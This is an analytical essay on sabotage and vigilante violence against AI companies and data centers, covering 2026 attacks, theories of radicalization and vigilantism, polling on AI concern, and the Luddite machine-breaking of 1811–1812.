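# Sabotage and vigilante violence against AI: causes, cases and prevention

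## What counts as extralegal action against a technology

Extralegal action against a technology is action outside the law meant to stop or punish something that the law permits or fails to prevent. Two attacks in April 2026 appeared to concern artificial intelligence (AI). On April 6 someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center in his district, and left a note reading "No Data Centers", according to PBS NewsHour's *Indianapolis councilman says shots fired at home* (2026). On April 10 someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Prosecutors have charged a 20-year-old Texan, who has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. Neither attack injured anyone.

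### What people object to

The AI discussed here is mostly large models, which are programs that companies train on huge amounts of text and other data. These models can write, program computers and carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the strongest ones. Training and running them takes data centers, which are buildings full of servers that need a lot of electricity and cooling. Someone who dislikes AI may therefore find a data center being built near their home, with a zoning hearing about it.

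The complaints are largely unrelated. Some people fear for their jobs. People near planned data centers usually worry about electricity and water. PBS NewsHour reported that consumer advocates warn the centers could raise electric rates and deplete wells, and that confidential deals between developers and utilities make it hard to tell who is paying for the power. Other people object to surveillance or to military use. The anarchists who set fire to the construction site of an AI campus at Meudon, France, in November 2025 accused the data center company Equinix of complicity in both, according to *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026), an analysis for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism. Others fear existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanent loss of human control. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam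 Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) quotes court documents in which the defendant writes of "our impending extinction".

Opponents of AI can ask a council to refuse a rezoning or a regulator to look into a power contract, but it is much less clear whom they could petition about the risk of human extinction.

A person can hold any of these views, even in a radical form, without being violent. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, treats Pause AI and Stop AI, two campaigns against the current course of AI development, as expressions of real public concern rather than extremism. It also describes a group called Anti-Tech Revolution, which proposes to dismantle the entire technological system by legal and nonviolent means.

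### From protest to violence

Lawful opposition includes complaints, lawsuits, petitions, marches and strikes. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people made explicit demands of those who had built or deployed an AI system. British students forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that had graded their A-level exams. Activists in Indiana and Missouri blocked data centers, and protests by Google employees halted the company's contracts for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program. Some efforts succeeded, though often only in part or for a time, and institutions commonly responded by denying responsibility, playing down the harm or stalling. The researchers chose the cases for depth and variety, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often such efforts succeed.

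Civil disobedience is a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law by people who want to change a law or policy and accept the legal consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* sets out this usual account, which comes from the philosopher John Rawls. A standard example is an anti-nuclear activist who walks onto a military base and waits for the police. Accepting punishment shows that the protester rejects one law or policy and not the rule of law. Democratic states have no crime called civil disobedience, so courts convict such people of trespass or disturbing the peace.

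Leaking fits this account less well. Edward Snowden secretly copied classified documents on surveillance by the US National Security Agency, then named himself and defended what he had done. Some philosophers count that as civil disobedience because he took responsibility afterwards. Others call any covert act uncivil but leave open whether it was justified. Snowden also left the country and did not stand trial, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement to accept the consequences.

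The definition of sabotage is disputed. Here it means deliberate damage to machines, buildings, networks or data in order to stop their use. *Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism* (Manson, 2024) notes a looser sense, in which thwarting someone's plan counts even if nothing breaks. Lecture notes from Manchester University reproduce the philosopher Michael Martin's four conditions for environmental sabotage: the saboteur aims to stop or slow something believed to harm the environment, acts from moral or religious concern, breaks the law, and does not act publicly. The second condition excludes vandalism done from boredom, malice or revenge. The fourth distinguishes saboteurs from people engaged in civil disobedience, who want an audience.

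Real cases blur that last boundary. Much like Snowden, Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya acted covertly and then confessed openly. In July 2017 they claimed responsibility for damaging the Dakota Access oil pipeline and its construction machinery. Manson cites one activist group's estimate that they did about $6 million of damage and delayed the oil by two months. Reznicek received eight years in prison and Montoya six.

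Officials, much of the public and many scholars regard breaking a machine as violence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons for this view: the liberal idea that property is an extension of the person, and the assumption that people who destroy things will go on to hurt people. Some theorists put property damage in a category of its own. Others think a protester can do minor damage and remain nonviolent if the damage is clearly part of the message, as when pacifists hammer the nose cones of warheads.

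Manson goes further and argues from self-defense. If a person may break an attacker's weapon, then a person may sometimes break a machine that endangers lives. Manson borrows conditions for this from just war theory: a just cause, a reasonable chance of success, proportionality, necessity, and discrimination between legitimate targets and everyone else. Manson takes seriously the objection that saboteurs in a democracy override a decision reached by fair procedures and impose their private morality on their neighbors, but replies that nobody is entitled to vote away basic human rights, so defending those rights does not impose a private morality. Even if Manson is right, few actual attacks would meet the conditions. In January 2026 an anarchist network called the Vulkangruppe claimed an attack on power cables in Berlin, which it presented as a blow against fossil fuels and AI's energy-intensive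 data centers. Lubrano reports that the attack cut off power to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. Hardly any of the people affected can have helped build AI, and it is hard to see how a blackout in Berlin gave anyone a reasonable chance of stopping it.

A threat can be a crime even if no one is hurt and no property is damaged. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege the man charged over the attack on Altman's home then went to OpenAI's headquarters and told security guards he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside.

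The most extreme form of extralegal action is violence against people, which most ethical views prohibit most firmly. In 2011 an eco-extremist network in Mexico, Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, killed a nanotechnology scientist. Manson, who defends some sabotage, uses the same just-war conditions to explain why an activist may sometimes target property but may not target people.

The law makes different distinctions. The US government classes environmental sabotage as terrorism. Vanderheiden, in *Eco-terrorism or Justified Resistance?*, rejects that classification for attacks on inanimate objects, and Manson adds that it may backfire, since an activist who expects a terrorist's sentence has less reason to stop at property. In the Altman case, the federal prosecutor said the government would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public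 policy or coerce officials, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). Whether an attack targets property or people can also be disputed. The defense called the firebombing "a property crime at best", Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reported, while the district attorney charged attempted murder. Both sides are describing the same bottle thrown at the same house, but they differ over what the thrower meant to happen.

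### When an attack is vigilantism

People usually explain vigilantism as taking the law into one's own hands, but scholars have found that phrase hard to work with. Bateson (2021) shows in *The Politics of Vigilantism* that political scientists apply the word "vigilantism" to behavior as different as uncivil disobedience, terrorism and violence on behalf of the established order.

An earlier attempt to pin it down came from the criminologist Les Johnston. Johnston (1996), in *What Is Vigilantism?*, proposed six features, all of them necessary:

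1. The participants plan the act beforehand.
2. They are private citizens who take part voluntarily.
3. They exercise a kind of "autonomous citizenship", and so make up a social movement.
4. They use or threaten force.
5. They are reacting to a breach of established norms, whether the breach is actual, potential or merely alleged.
6. They aim to control crime or other infractions by offering security to themselves and to others.

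Johnston did not assume that vigilantes break the law or that they punish anybody.

Bateson defines vigilantism more briefly, as "the extralegal prevention, investigation, or punishment of offenses". This makes illegality essential and drops Johnston's requirements of force and a social movement. The University of Colorado Boulder recounts her favorite illustration, the case of the Toronto grocer David Chen. In 2009 Chen and some of his staff chased a man they believed had stolen plants from the shop, tied him up and put him in a van. The police arrested them along with the alleged thief, though Chen was eventually cleared. Chen is a vigilante under Bateson's definition but a doubtful case under Johnston's, since a grocer and a few employees hardly make up a social movement. Johnston's third condition would also exclude many of the attacks on technology that Lubrano describes, because lone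 individuals and small cells carry out most of them. Combining Johnston's force with Bateson's illegality gives a workable definition: vigilantes are private people who use or threaten force, outside the law, to do what they think the authorities should be doing.

The word "offenses" in Bateson's definition is awkward here because building a data center with a permit, unlike theft, is not a crime. People who attack a lawful technology must therefore either allege a crime that the authorities are ignoring or appeal to a rule that they think ought to exist.

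The arson at Meudon fits the first pattern. The attackers' statement accused Equinix of complicity in genocide, a grave crime in international law, and they set out to punish the company themselves. The arson fits whether or not the accusation was true, because Johnston includes "alleged" breaches. If the prosecution's account is right, the attack on Altman's home also fits, as an attempt to prevent what the attacker saw as a catastrophe that the government was permitting. The defense says its client was in acute psychosis. If so, describing the attack as enforcement of a rule may attribute more logic to it than it had.

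The Indianapolis shooting fits less easily. A public commission had approved a rezoning and Gibson had said he agreed with it, and no one has named a rule that this broke. If the note meant what it appears to mean, the shooting was political intimidation, an attempt to frighten an official over a lawful decision.

Other attacks are a destructive form of protest. Lubrano cites the sabotage of French high-speed rail lines at the opening of the 2024 Paris Olympics, which disrupted travel for about 800,000 passengers. An email sent a few days later called the Games a celebration of nationalism and a testing ground for mass policing. The sabotage had a message but was not meant to punish a particular offender. A worker who wrecks a machine in revenge for losing a job to it need not believe that anyone broke a rule.

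Anti-technology extremists believe that modern technology as a system must be destroyed, by violence if necessary. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", killed three people and injured 23 in the United States between 1978 and 1996 in pursuit of that belief. In April 2026 Italian police arrested a 26-year-old in Rome on suspicion of preparing attacks inspired by him. Unlike vigilantes, who complain that the authorities are not doing their job, extremists of this kind do not want the authorities to do it better.

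Siegel takes a broader view in *Vigilantism and Political Vision*, analyzing vigilantism as a political initiative that aims to realign power immediately, in line with a vision of how the polity should be. The Indianapolis shooting might well qualify under that view. The narrower definition is more useful for explaining and preventing attacks, because it singles out people whose stated grievance is that nobody in authority will act, and some of them might stop if the authorities did.

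Opposition to a technology can also be mixed with other motives, and the same damage can result from any of them. In spring 2025, anarchist blogs called for attacks on Tesla as a symbol of surveillance and false environmentalism, while much larger crowds protested lawfully against the role of its chief executive, Elon Musk, in the US government. Adam Matthew Lansky has pleaded guilty to attempted arson over the January 2025 firebombing of a Tesla dealership in Salem, Oregon (Williams, 2026, *Oregon man pleads guilty in Tesla firebombing that damaged 7 vehicles*). The offense alone does not show whether his quarrel was with the cars, the company or Musk.

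### Gaps in the evidence

Nobody has compiled a comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks. According to Lubrano, existing databases either miss such attacks or file them under broader headings such as "left-wing", "anarchist", "radical environmentalist" or "right-wing". Europol, the EU's police agency, attributes 36 percent of completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks in Europe in 2025 to left-wing and anarchist groups, compared with 26 percent in 2024 and 46 percent in 2023. Those figures do not show how many of the attacks involved technology, and they exclude attacks on phone masts by far-right militants. Some totals rely solely on groups' own claims, and groups that want to be feared have good reason to exaggerate. Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, for example, has claimed 48 attacks.

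This weakens claims about trends. Lubrano compares a run of incidents between November 2025 and April 2026 with earlier examples and concludes that attacks are escalating. That may be right, but without a count for the quieter years, it is hard to tell whether attacks or only news reports of them have increased. Lubrano's other claim, that unconnected attackers are converging on similar targets, is better supported, because several of them issued statements saying what they had attacked and why.

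Several of the most prominent cases also rest on allegations that no court had tested when these accounts appeared. The Rome suspect had been arrested but not convicted. In July 2026 the defendant in the Altman case faced state and federal charges, with a preliminary hearing set for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco. The first reports on the Indianapolis shooting had little evidence of the shooter's motive beyond a three-word note.

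## Why a few people with a grievance turn to violence

One explanation of attacks on a technology combines ideas from several theories of political violence into a sequence of five steps. First, someone feels harmed by the technology, or expects to be. Second, they blame somebody for it. Third, they come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that they have no legal way to get a remedy, a perception known as institutional closure. Fourth, they decide that violence would be justified. Fifth, they have a person or a building within reach. Most people who reach one step do not go on to the next.

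### What people feel harmed by

*Stop the Machines* (Lubrano, 2025) sorts opposition to technology since the Industrial Revolution into three kinds of perceived threat. A material threat endangers livelihoods, as when new machines change how people make things and put particular trades at risk. An ontological threat endangers people's sense of who they are and how they belong to each other and to nature. A translator who keeps her salary but now spends the day correcting a machine's drafts might feel this kind of threat. An existential threat endangers the survival of humanity.

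Lubrano traces the most violent strain of anti-technology thinking to the third kind. Someone who fears losing a job might accept compensation or a rule about the machine. A person who thinks technology itself will destroy humanity is harder to satisfy with a compromise, and the extremists Lubrano studies have given up on regulation and reform. They also expect a catastrophe soon, so waiting seems irresponsible to them.

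This existential threat is broader than existential risk from AI, because Kaczynski's admirers object to the whole technological system. Someone who fears a runaway AI may accept all other technology, and might be satisfied if governments halted one line of research. Lubrano calls the violent adherents a fringe and writes in *A Silent Escalation* (2026) that most people who worry about AI and other new technologies do not advocate violence.

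In April 2026 Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, extended Lubrano's typology to AI in the *CTC Sentinel*, a journal published at West Point. Most work on AI and terrorism deals with how terrorists might use AI. According to The Soufan Center (2026), Veilleux-Lepage instead asks whether AI is shaping the social conditions from which violence has emerged in the past. He divides the grievances into three domains.

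Economic grievances concern who AI harms and who profits from it. They include lost jobs, the concentration of wealth in a few companies, and the electricity and water that data centers use. Losing status can hurt as much as losing income, because people whose skilled work is taken over by a machine may conclude that their skill was never worth much.

The category of state and institutional power covers two complaints, that governments fail to restrain AI and that they use it for surveillance, policing and war. Veilleux-Lepage also puts the fear of extinction here, because people who fear it complain that institutions are too slow or too compromised to stop the companies. The harm they fear has not happened, so their argument for acting rests entirely on a prediction.

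Social and personal grievances include loneliness, loss of identity and direct injury, such as a suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. In such a case, the aggrieved person may be the victim's parent or sibling.

The two researchers differ on who is likely to act. Lubrano focuses on anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists, while Veilleux-Lepage expects grievances about AI to spread well beyond those groups, often outside any movement. If the prosecution is right, the Altman case supports Veilleux-Lepage's view, because the fear that AI will cause human extinction is not part of any of those three ideologies.

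### Blame and the belief that nobody will act

Veilleux-Lepage's main addition is the accountability gap, in which someone is harmed through an AI system and no identifiable person seems responsible. Engineers design a system, a company sells it, an agency buys it and a clerk reads out the result. Each of them can truthfully say they didn't decide what happened to a particular person.

If anything, the lack of a clear culprit ought to make violence less likely, since researchers on political violence have long held that people need someone to blame before discontent turns into action. Veilleux-Lepage argues that people shift the blame to whoever or whatever visibly represents the system, such as a chief executive, a councilor or a data center. That is plausible, but people who can't find a culprit may also just give up, and he supports his view with historical analogies rather than data.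 The two attacks of April 2026 don't settle the question, because Altman and Gibson had both publicly backed what their attackers apparently opposed, so the attackers didn't need a substitute for a hidden decision-maker.

The belief that nobody will act comes partly from what Veilleux-Lepage calls the tempo problem. Courts, regulators, retraining schemes and licensing boards take years or decades to adapt, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within months of its release in November 2022. When a technology spreads that much faster than institutions can respond, people conclude that there is no remedy, and Veilleux-Lepage thinks they are often right.

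Some of the industry's own leaders agree that AI is developing too fast. They have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, but President Trump has resisted one for fear of losing ground to China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). A Utah schoolteacher told Ortutay and Sanders that the government was letting the companies do whatever they wanted.

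Institutional closure is hard to define, though. Residents of Gibson's district protested against the data center, and a public commission approved the rezoning anyway. If losing counts as closure, then every democratic decision closes a legal route for somebody. If only the refusal of a hearing counts, the Indianapolis shooting is a poor example, because the opponents used a legal route and lost. Because the term refers to a perception, an analyst can nearly always find closure after an attack but would struggle to measure it beforehand.

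### One denied claim

In an invented case, a woman lives on a disability benefit. An automated system that the benefits agency bought from a contractor reclassifies her as fit for work and stops her payments, so she can't pay her rent.

The caseworker tells her that the computer made the decision. The agency's managers, who chose the system, have never seen her file, and the contractor's engineers, who set its thresholds months earlier, have never heard of her. She may decide that nobody was at fault, or blame herself for filling in a form badly, and in either case she does not move closer to violence. If she looks for someone else to blame, she will most likely choose the caseworker, who had no power to overrule the system. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on automation, calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

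Next she appeals. If someone reads her file within two weeks and restores the money, she may stay angry, but she has learned that complaining works. If she instead waits eight months, is refused without explanation and can't afford a lawyer, she has good reason to think the appeal was a formality. She could still go to a newspaper, join a lawsuit or campaign against the minister.

Even if she thought all of that was hopeless, she would not conclude from that alone that she may hurt someone. She would also have to believe that the wrong done to her entitles her to use force, and most people would never accept that, whatever an agency did to them. Her brother, who has watched her lose her home, might accept it before she does.

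An attacker could most easily reach the local benefits office and its front-desk staff, who had the least to do with the decision. If the office hired guards, the attacker might choose a less protected target, which is known as target substitution. A named official with the authority to overrule the system would interrupt the path to violence at two points, because the person with the grievance would know whom to complain to and would have a reason to try.

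### The base-rate objection

The early stages of this process apply to very many people, but hardly any of them attack anyone. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of US adults are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who are very concerned. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so about 100 million are very concerned. Only a handful of people with a grievance against AI are known to have carried out attacks.

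Other polls found similar results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 adults in late September 2026 by the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that 61% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area in June and July, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March.

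Many people who worry about AI also distrust the politicians and companies responsible for it, so distrust does little to distinguish the few who turn to violence. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But these figures don't show that people have given up on legal remedies. In the same Quinnipiac survey, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. People can want a rule and doubt that it will ever come, but those who have lost all faith in government don't usually want it to set safety standards.

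Worry about AI is also not necessarily strong. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) describes a September poll in which only 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority. That was more than double the share in December, but far behind the cost of living and jobs. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern about extinction rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

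Veilleux-Lepage anticipates the objection and replies that grievance is necessary for this violence but not sufficient, since other processes must act on a small number of the aggrieved before anyone attacks. The number of attackers equals the number of people who feel harmed, times the share of those who blame someone, times the share of those who think legal routes are closed, and so on for the last two links. If we start with the 100 million very concerned adults and one in fifty passes each of the four remaining links, 16 people are left (100 million divided by 50⁴, or 6.25 million).

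The one-in-fifty figure is made up. If it were one in twenty-five at just one link, there would be 32 attackers, and polls on worry about AI would look exactly the same. The chain is therefore as consistent with several hundred attackers as with a handful, and nobody can use it to forecast violence without knowing the shares. Worry about AI is also close to useless as a warning sign, since a list of very concerned people would contain millions of harmless people for every dangerous one.

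The claim of necessity is also weaker than it sounds. Analysts count an attack as anti-AI because the attacker had a complaint about AI. They don't count a thief who wrecks a data center's cooling system while stealing copper, so grievance is present in every case partly by definition. The claim that institutional closure is necessary is more interesting because it could turn out to be false. Testing it would require cases in which people suffered harm, found no remedy and stayed peaceful, as well as cases in which people had a remedy and attacked anyway. Veilleux-Lepage draws his analogies mostly from technologies and industries that people did attack, and he acknowledges that he has not tested the framework on a representative set of cases.

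### Radical opinions and radical acts

Veilleux-Lepage relies on two older models from psychology to explain why only a few people turn to violence. In the first, published in 2005, Fathali Moghaddam compared the path to terrorism to a staircase that narrows as it rises. Each higher floor has fewer people on it, and they have fewer choices open to them.

Everyone starts on the ground floor, where people judge whether society treats them fairly. Some who feel unfairly treated climb to the first floor and look for ways to improve their position or gain a say in decisions. Those who find none go on to the second, where they turn their anger on an enemy, often one a leader has pointed out. On the third floor they adopt a morality that makes violence a duty. On the fourth they join a terrorist organization and learn to see the world as "us" and "them". The few who reach the fifth floor overcome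 the ordinary reluctance to kill, then carry out an attack.

The first floor roughly corresponds to institutional closure, and the second resembles the shifting of blame that Veilleux-Lepage describes. The upper floors fit anti-technology violence less well. Moghaddam was writing about organizations that recruit and train people, but most of the attackers Lubrano describes act alone or in small cells, and a person acting alone has to persuade and train themselves. The order of the floors is also doubtful, because the woman in the invented case might blame someone before she appeals, or do both on the same day.

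Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko describe two separate pyramids, one of opinion and one of action, rather than a single path to violence. At the base of the opinion pyramid are people who don't care about a cause. Above them are sympathizers, then people who think violence for the cause is justified, and at the top people who feel a personal duty to commit it. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through lawful activists and those who break the law, to terrorists. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and someone high in one may be low in the other. Most people with extreme opinions never act on them. Some who do act have no strong opinions and join in because of a friend, a desire for excitement or a wish for personal revenge.

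Surveys mostly measure the opinion pyramid, and not very reliably. In the Harvard Youth Poll (2025), 39% of young Americans accepted political violence in at least one of the circumstances listed. Of the circumstances the pollsters mention, the most widely accepted was a government violating individual rights, at 28%. Respondents who chose that one may have been picturing a revolt against a dictator. Ryan Kennedy, a researcher at Ohio State University, tried to find out what people mean by such answers. For a preliminary study, *Support for Violence in the U.S.*, he used an AI interviewer to ask 502 people two standard poll questions. IDEA, the institute where he works, describes his later survey in *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), which reports that far fewer people endorse political violence when an interviewer probes their answers than ordinary polls suggest.

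Poll findings also conflict on whether hardship matters. Harvard's pollsters tie acceptance of violence to emotional and economic strain far more than to political identity. Gallup, which surveyed over 20,000 US adults of all ages, found no differences by income. Both could be right, since people can feel strained on a good salary, and Veilleux-Lepage holds that how a person experiences a harm matters more than its severity. Age was the strongest predictor in Gallup's data, with adults under 30 the most accepting of violence. In the Annenberg survey, under-30s were also the age group most opposed to local data centers, at 70%. Because the two surveys used different samples, they do not show that the same young people hold both views.

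### Distrust of the authorities and support for vigilantes

Research on vigilantism bears more directly on institutional closure. In *Institutional Ineffectiveness, Illegitimacy, and Public Support for Vigilantism in Latin America*, Nivette (2016) studied who approves of killing suspected criminals outside the law. She used data from the 2012 AmericasBarometer, a large opinion survey, for 323 provinces in 18 countries. Her statistical model separated differences between individuals from differences between the places where they lived, and controlled for many other factors.

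The most consistent predictors of support for extralegal violence were seeing the institutions of justice as illegitimate, having been a victim of crime, and favoring harsh punishment. A higher provincial homicide rate, an objective measure of danger, raised support only in certain situations. That fits the idea that people's beliefs about the authorities matter more than actual local conditions. Cruz and Kloppe-Santamaría (2019), in *Determinants of Support for Extralegal Violence in Latin America and the Caribbean*, found more support for such violence in societies where fewer people backed the political system. Their study covered 23 countries but used the same 2012 survey, so it is only partly independent confirmation.

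A survey taken at one moment can't show that distrust causes support for vigilantes, because a desire for harsh punishment could lead people both to distrust lenient courts and to admire vigilantes. Experiments are better at testing for cause. *Taking the Law into Our Hands*, a Vanderbilt University dissertation, describes a game in which participants risked real money and could confront a mock thief. They were more willing to confront the thief when their neighbors were likely to help and the police were unlikely to step in. The neighbors also had more influence when the police were unreliable.

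Scholars disagree about how a state's weakness affects vigilantism. *State Absenteeism* (Angell, 2025) uses data on police stations in Guatemala to measure the state's presence, and argues that its absence is a cause of vigilantism that existing explanations miss. Others argue that vigilantism can grow as the state gets stronger, because people then fear that its courts will let offenders off lightly.

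All of this research concerns crime, which limits what we can learn from it about violence against AI. A villager who backs a lynching usually wants someone to enforce an existing law. A data center with a permit breaks no law, so distrust of the police may have little to do with opposition to it. Two of Nivette's three main predictors, having been a victim of crime and favoring harsh punishment, have no obvious counterpart among people who fear for their jobs or for humanity. Most of this research also measures approval of violence, and much less is known about who takes part. In the Vanderbilt game, people were bolder when they could count on their neighbors. That makes sense for a crowd chasing a thief, but it does little to explain a person who carries out a firebombing alone.

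## Lost livelihoods: the Luddites and the Swing riots

The English machine breakers of the early nineteenth century usually acted in groups. Their neighbors refused to inform on them, and they often told an owner beforehand which machine they objected to. The Luddites broke textile machinery between 1811 and 1816, mostly in Nottinghamshire, Yorkshire and Lancashire. In the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, farm laborers attacked threshing machines. Both groups faced what Lubrano calls a material threat, the loss of their livelihoods.

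"Luddite" now means a person with an unthinking dislike of technology. Randall (2006), in *Engines of Mischief*, traces that meaning to Victorian pride in industry and argues that it misrepresents what the Luddites thought about machines. The Luddites had different trades and complaints, but they all lived through the same slump. The textile trades had lost their American market because of Britain's economic war with Napoleon, and bad harvests in 1810 and 1811 had driven up the price of food.

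### What each trade wanted

Most stocking knitters in the Nottinghamshire villages rented their knitting frames. Merchants called hosiers gave out the work and paid by the piece, at falling rates. The knitters also resented hosiers who paid them in goods instead of cash or hired people who had not served an apprenticeship. Their main technical complaint was about wide frames, which produced a flat sheet of cloth that was cut up and sewn into cheap stockings. Nobody had objected when wide frames were used to make pantaloons, but making stockings on them took less skill, and the knitters thought the results would ruin the trade's reputation.

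The knitters also believed that these stockings were illegal. King Charles II had granted their trade company a charter, which they read as permitting only stockings knitted in one piece. The charter provided for the destruction of frames that made "spurious articles", and in January 1812 a declaration from "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest" cited it as authority for breaking frames. By their own account, these Luddites were enforcing a law that the authorities ignored, so they come close to the standard definition of vigilantes.

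Yorkshire's croppers, who finished woolen cloth by hand, objected to the shearing frame itself because it would have made their trade unnecessary. Old statutes had restricted a related machine, the gig mill, until large manufacturers campaigned against them and Parliament repealed them in 1809.

The cotton weavers of Lancashire and Cheshire feared the power loom, which by 1811 could weave coarse cloth at a profit and threatened the work they did at home. They tried and failed to negotiate limits on it with manufacturers. Their attacks overlapped with food riots and radical politics, so it is hard to say how many people in a given crowd cared about looms.

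Workers had few legal ways to resist. *The Pentrich Rising* notes that the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 banned collective bargaining by unions. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, describes 1809 as pivotal because Parliament repealed the law against hiring unapprenticed workers in the woolen trades that year. Workers sent mass petitions, one reportedly with more than 130,000 signatures, but got no meaningful help from the government.

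In Nottinghamshire, by contrast, the knitters organized their big petition only after the main wave of attacks had ended. They won a parliamentary committee and a bill to regulate the trade, but the House of Lords rejected the bill in July 1812. Lord Sidmouth told the House he hoped nobody would try to introduce such a principle again. Only scattered frame-breaking followed, down to 1817, which suggests that institutional closure does not lead straight to widespread violence. Troops and the fear of hanging may have kept the peace. The knitters could also remember an earlier defeat in the late 1770s, when a bill to regulate their wages failed and they destroyed about 300 frames belonging to a hosier who had testified against them.

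### From letters to murder

Knitters in the village of Arnold began the campaign early in 1811 by removing wires from the offending frames. According to Griffin, they left the wires in local churches as "hostages" for the hosiers' good behavior. On March 11, after a demonstration in Nottingham, a crowd went to Arnold and broke 50 or 60 frames. Two weeks later a meeting of hosiers recommended a return to the old prices, and the summer was mostly quiet.

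Trade then worsened, more hosiers turned to wide frames, and in November the attacks resumed. This time threatening letters came first, many signed "Ned Ludd". Ludd was supposedly an apprentice who had flattened a knitting frame with a hammer when told to adjust it. National Geographic's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally* quotes the scholar Steven Jones, who calls Ludd "a collective popular invention". The name let a few men in a village sound like an army under a general, and workers in other trades and counties soon adopted it.

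The letters typically stated a demand and a penalty. A letter from "General Justice" gave one manufacturer in Stockport seven days to remove certain machines. The writers said they would have burned his factory already, but other masters rented parts of it and did not deserve to suffer.

The attackers could be just as selective about what they broke. At Bulwell on November 10, defenders shot one of them dead. The rest forced their way in and smashed the wide frames and, in revenge, the furniture, but left the ordinary frames alone. In Yorkshire, a workshop owner named James Brook had dismantled his new shearing frame out of fear before the Luddites arrived. They smashed the pieces but left his hand shears undamaged. When some hosiers agreed to pay more, the knitters published a letter of thanks listing the hosiers' firms. Randall interprets the letter as a promise to spare the hosiers' property.

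By February 1, 1812, a Nottingham newspaper was reporting nearly 100 broken frames in a week. In *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire framework knitters*, Roberts (2017) lists 151 Luddite incidents in the East Midlands between March 1811 and February 1812, but considers the records too thin to say how many frames each attack destroyed. The government sent 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry to Nottingham. In *The machine breakers*, Hobsbawm (1952) puts the total force deployed against the Luddites at 12,000 men, far more than Wellington took to fight Napoleon's armies in the Iberian Peninsula in 1808.

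The violence escalated fastest in Yorkshire. By early April 1812 the croppers had broken most of the shearing frames in small workshops or frightened the owners into taking them down. That left the large mills, which were much harder to attack. About 300 people wrecked one at Horbury on April 9. Three nights later another crowd attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, where Cartwright and a party of soldiers fired on them from behind stone defenses. Two of the attackers died of their wounds.

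On April 18 someone shot at Cartwright on the road and missed. Nine days later gunmen killed another mill owner, William Horsfall, as he rode home from Huddersfield market. Horsfall had installed cannon at his mill, and the *Leeds Mercury* wrote that his enemies had attacked him because his property was too well defended. If so, this was an early case of target substitution, in which the violence moved from a building to a person. The gunmen may also have chosen Horsfall because he was a prominent member of the local committee against the Luddites and had allegedly boasted that he would ride up to his saddle girths in their blood.

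After the murder, the Yorkshire Luddites turned from attacking mills to raiding houses for guns. The authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813, three of them for killing Horsfall. In Lancashire, the defenders of a power-loom factory at Middleton killed five rioters on April 20, 1812. Four days later a crowd burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam looms. Mass arrests followed, and the attacks on machinery there largely ended.

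### The Frame Breaking Act

Breaking a knitting frame was already punishable by up to 14 years' transportation (exile to a penal colony) under a law of 1788. In February 1812 the government proposed to make it a hanging offense. UK Parliament's *The Frame Breaking Act*, dated March 20, 1812, imposed death for destroying a stocking or lace frame or the goods on it, or for entering a building by force to do so. Anyone in charge of somebody else's frame had to report any damage to the owner within 24 hours and go before a magistrate within 48. This requirement was aimed at knitters who rented frames, since ministers suspected many of them of helping the frame breakers. The law was to expire after two years.

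The bill's opponents thought it would make matters worse. In Hansard's *Frame Work Bill*, the record of the House of Commons debate on February 17, several of them pointed out that no court had convicted anyone under the existing law. They blamed this on witnesses' refusal to come forward, not on the law being too mild, and said witnesses would be even less willing to speak if their evidence could hang a neighbor. Opponents also wanted a committee to investigate the causes of the riots, because the House knew almost nothing about them and was about to legislate on life and death. A supporter of the bill replied that peace "would be cheaply purchased by the forfeiture of a few lives".

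Nottingham's town clerk had heard the same warning from his own informants, who said they would stop helping him if frame-breaking became a capital crime. They seem to have been right about the effect on prosecutions. *Luddites and the Law* (2011), a post on the legal blog Slaw, suggests that nobody was ever convicted under the Act. In March 1812 a Nottinghamshire court convicted five men and sentenced them to seven or 14 years' transportation, but it had to use the 1788 law because their offenses predated the new one.

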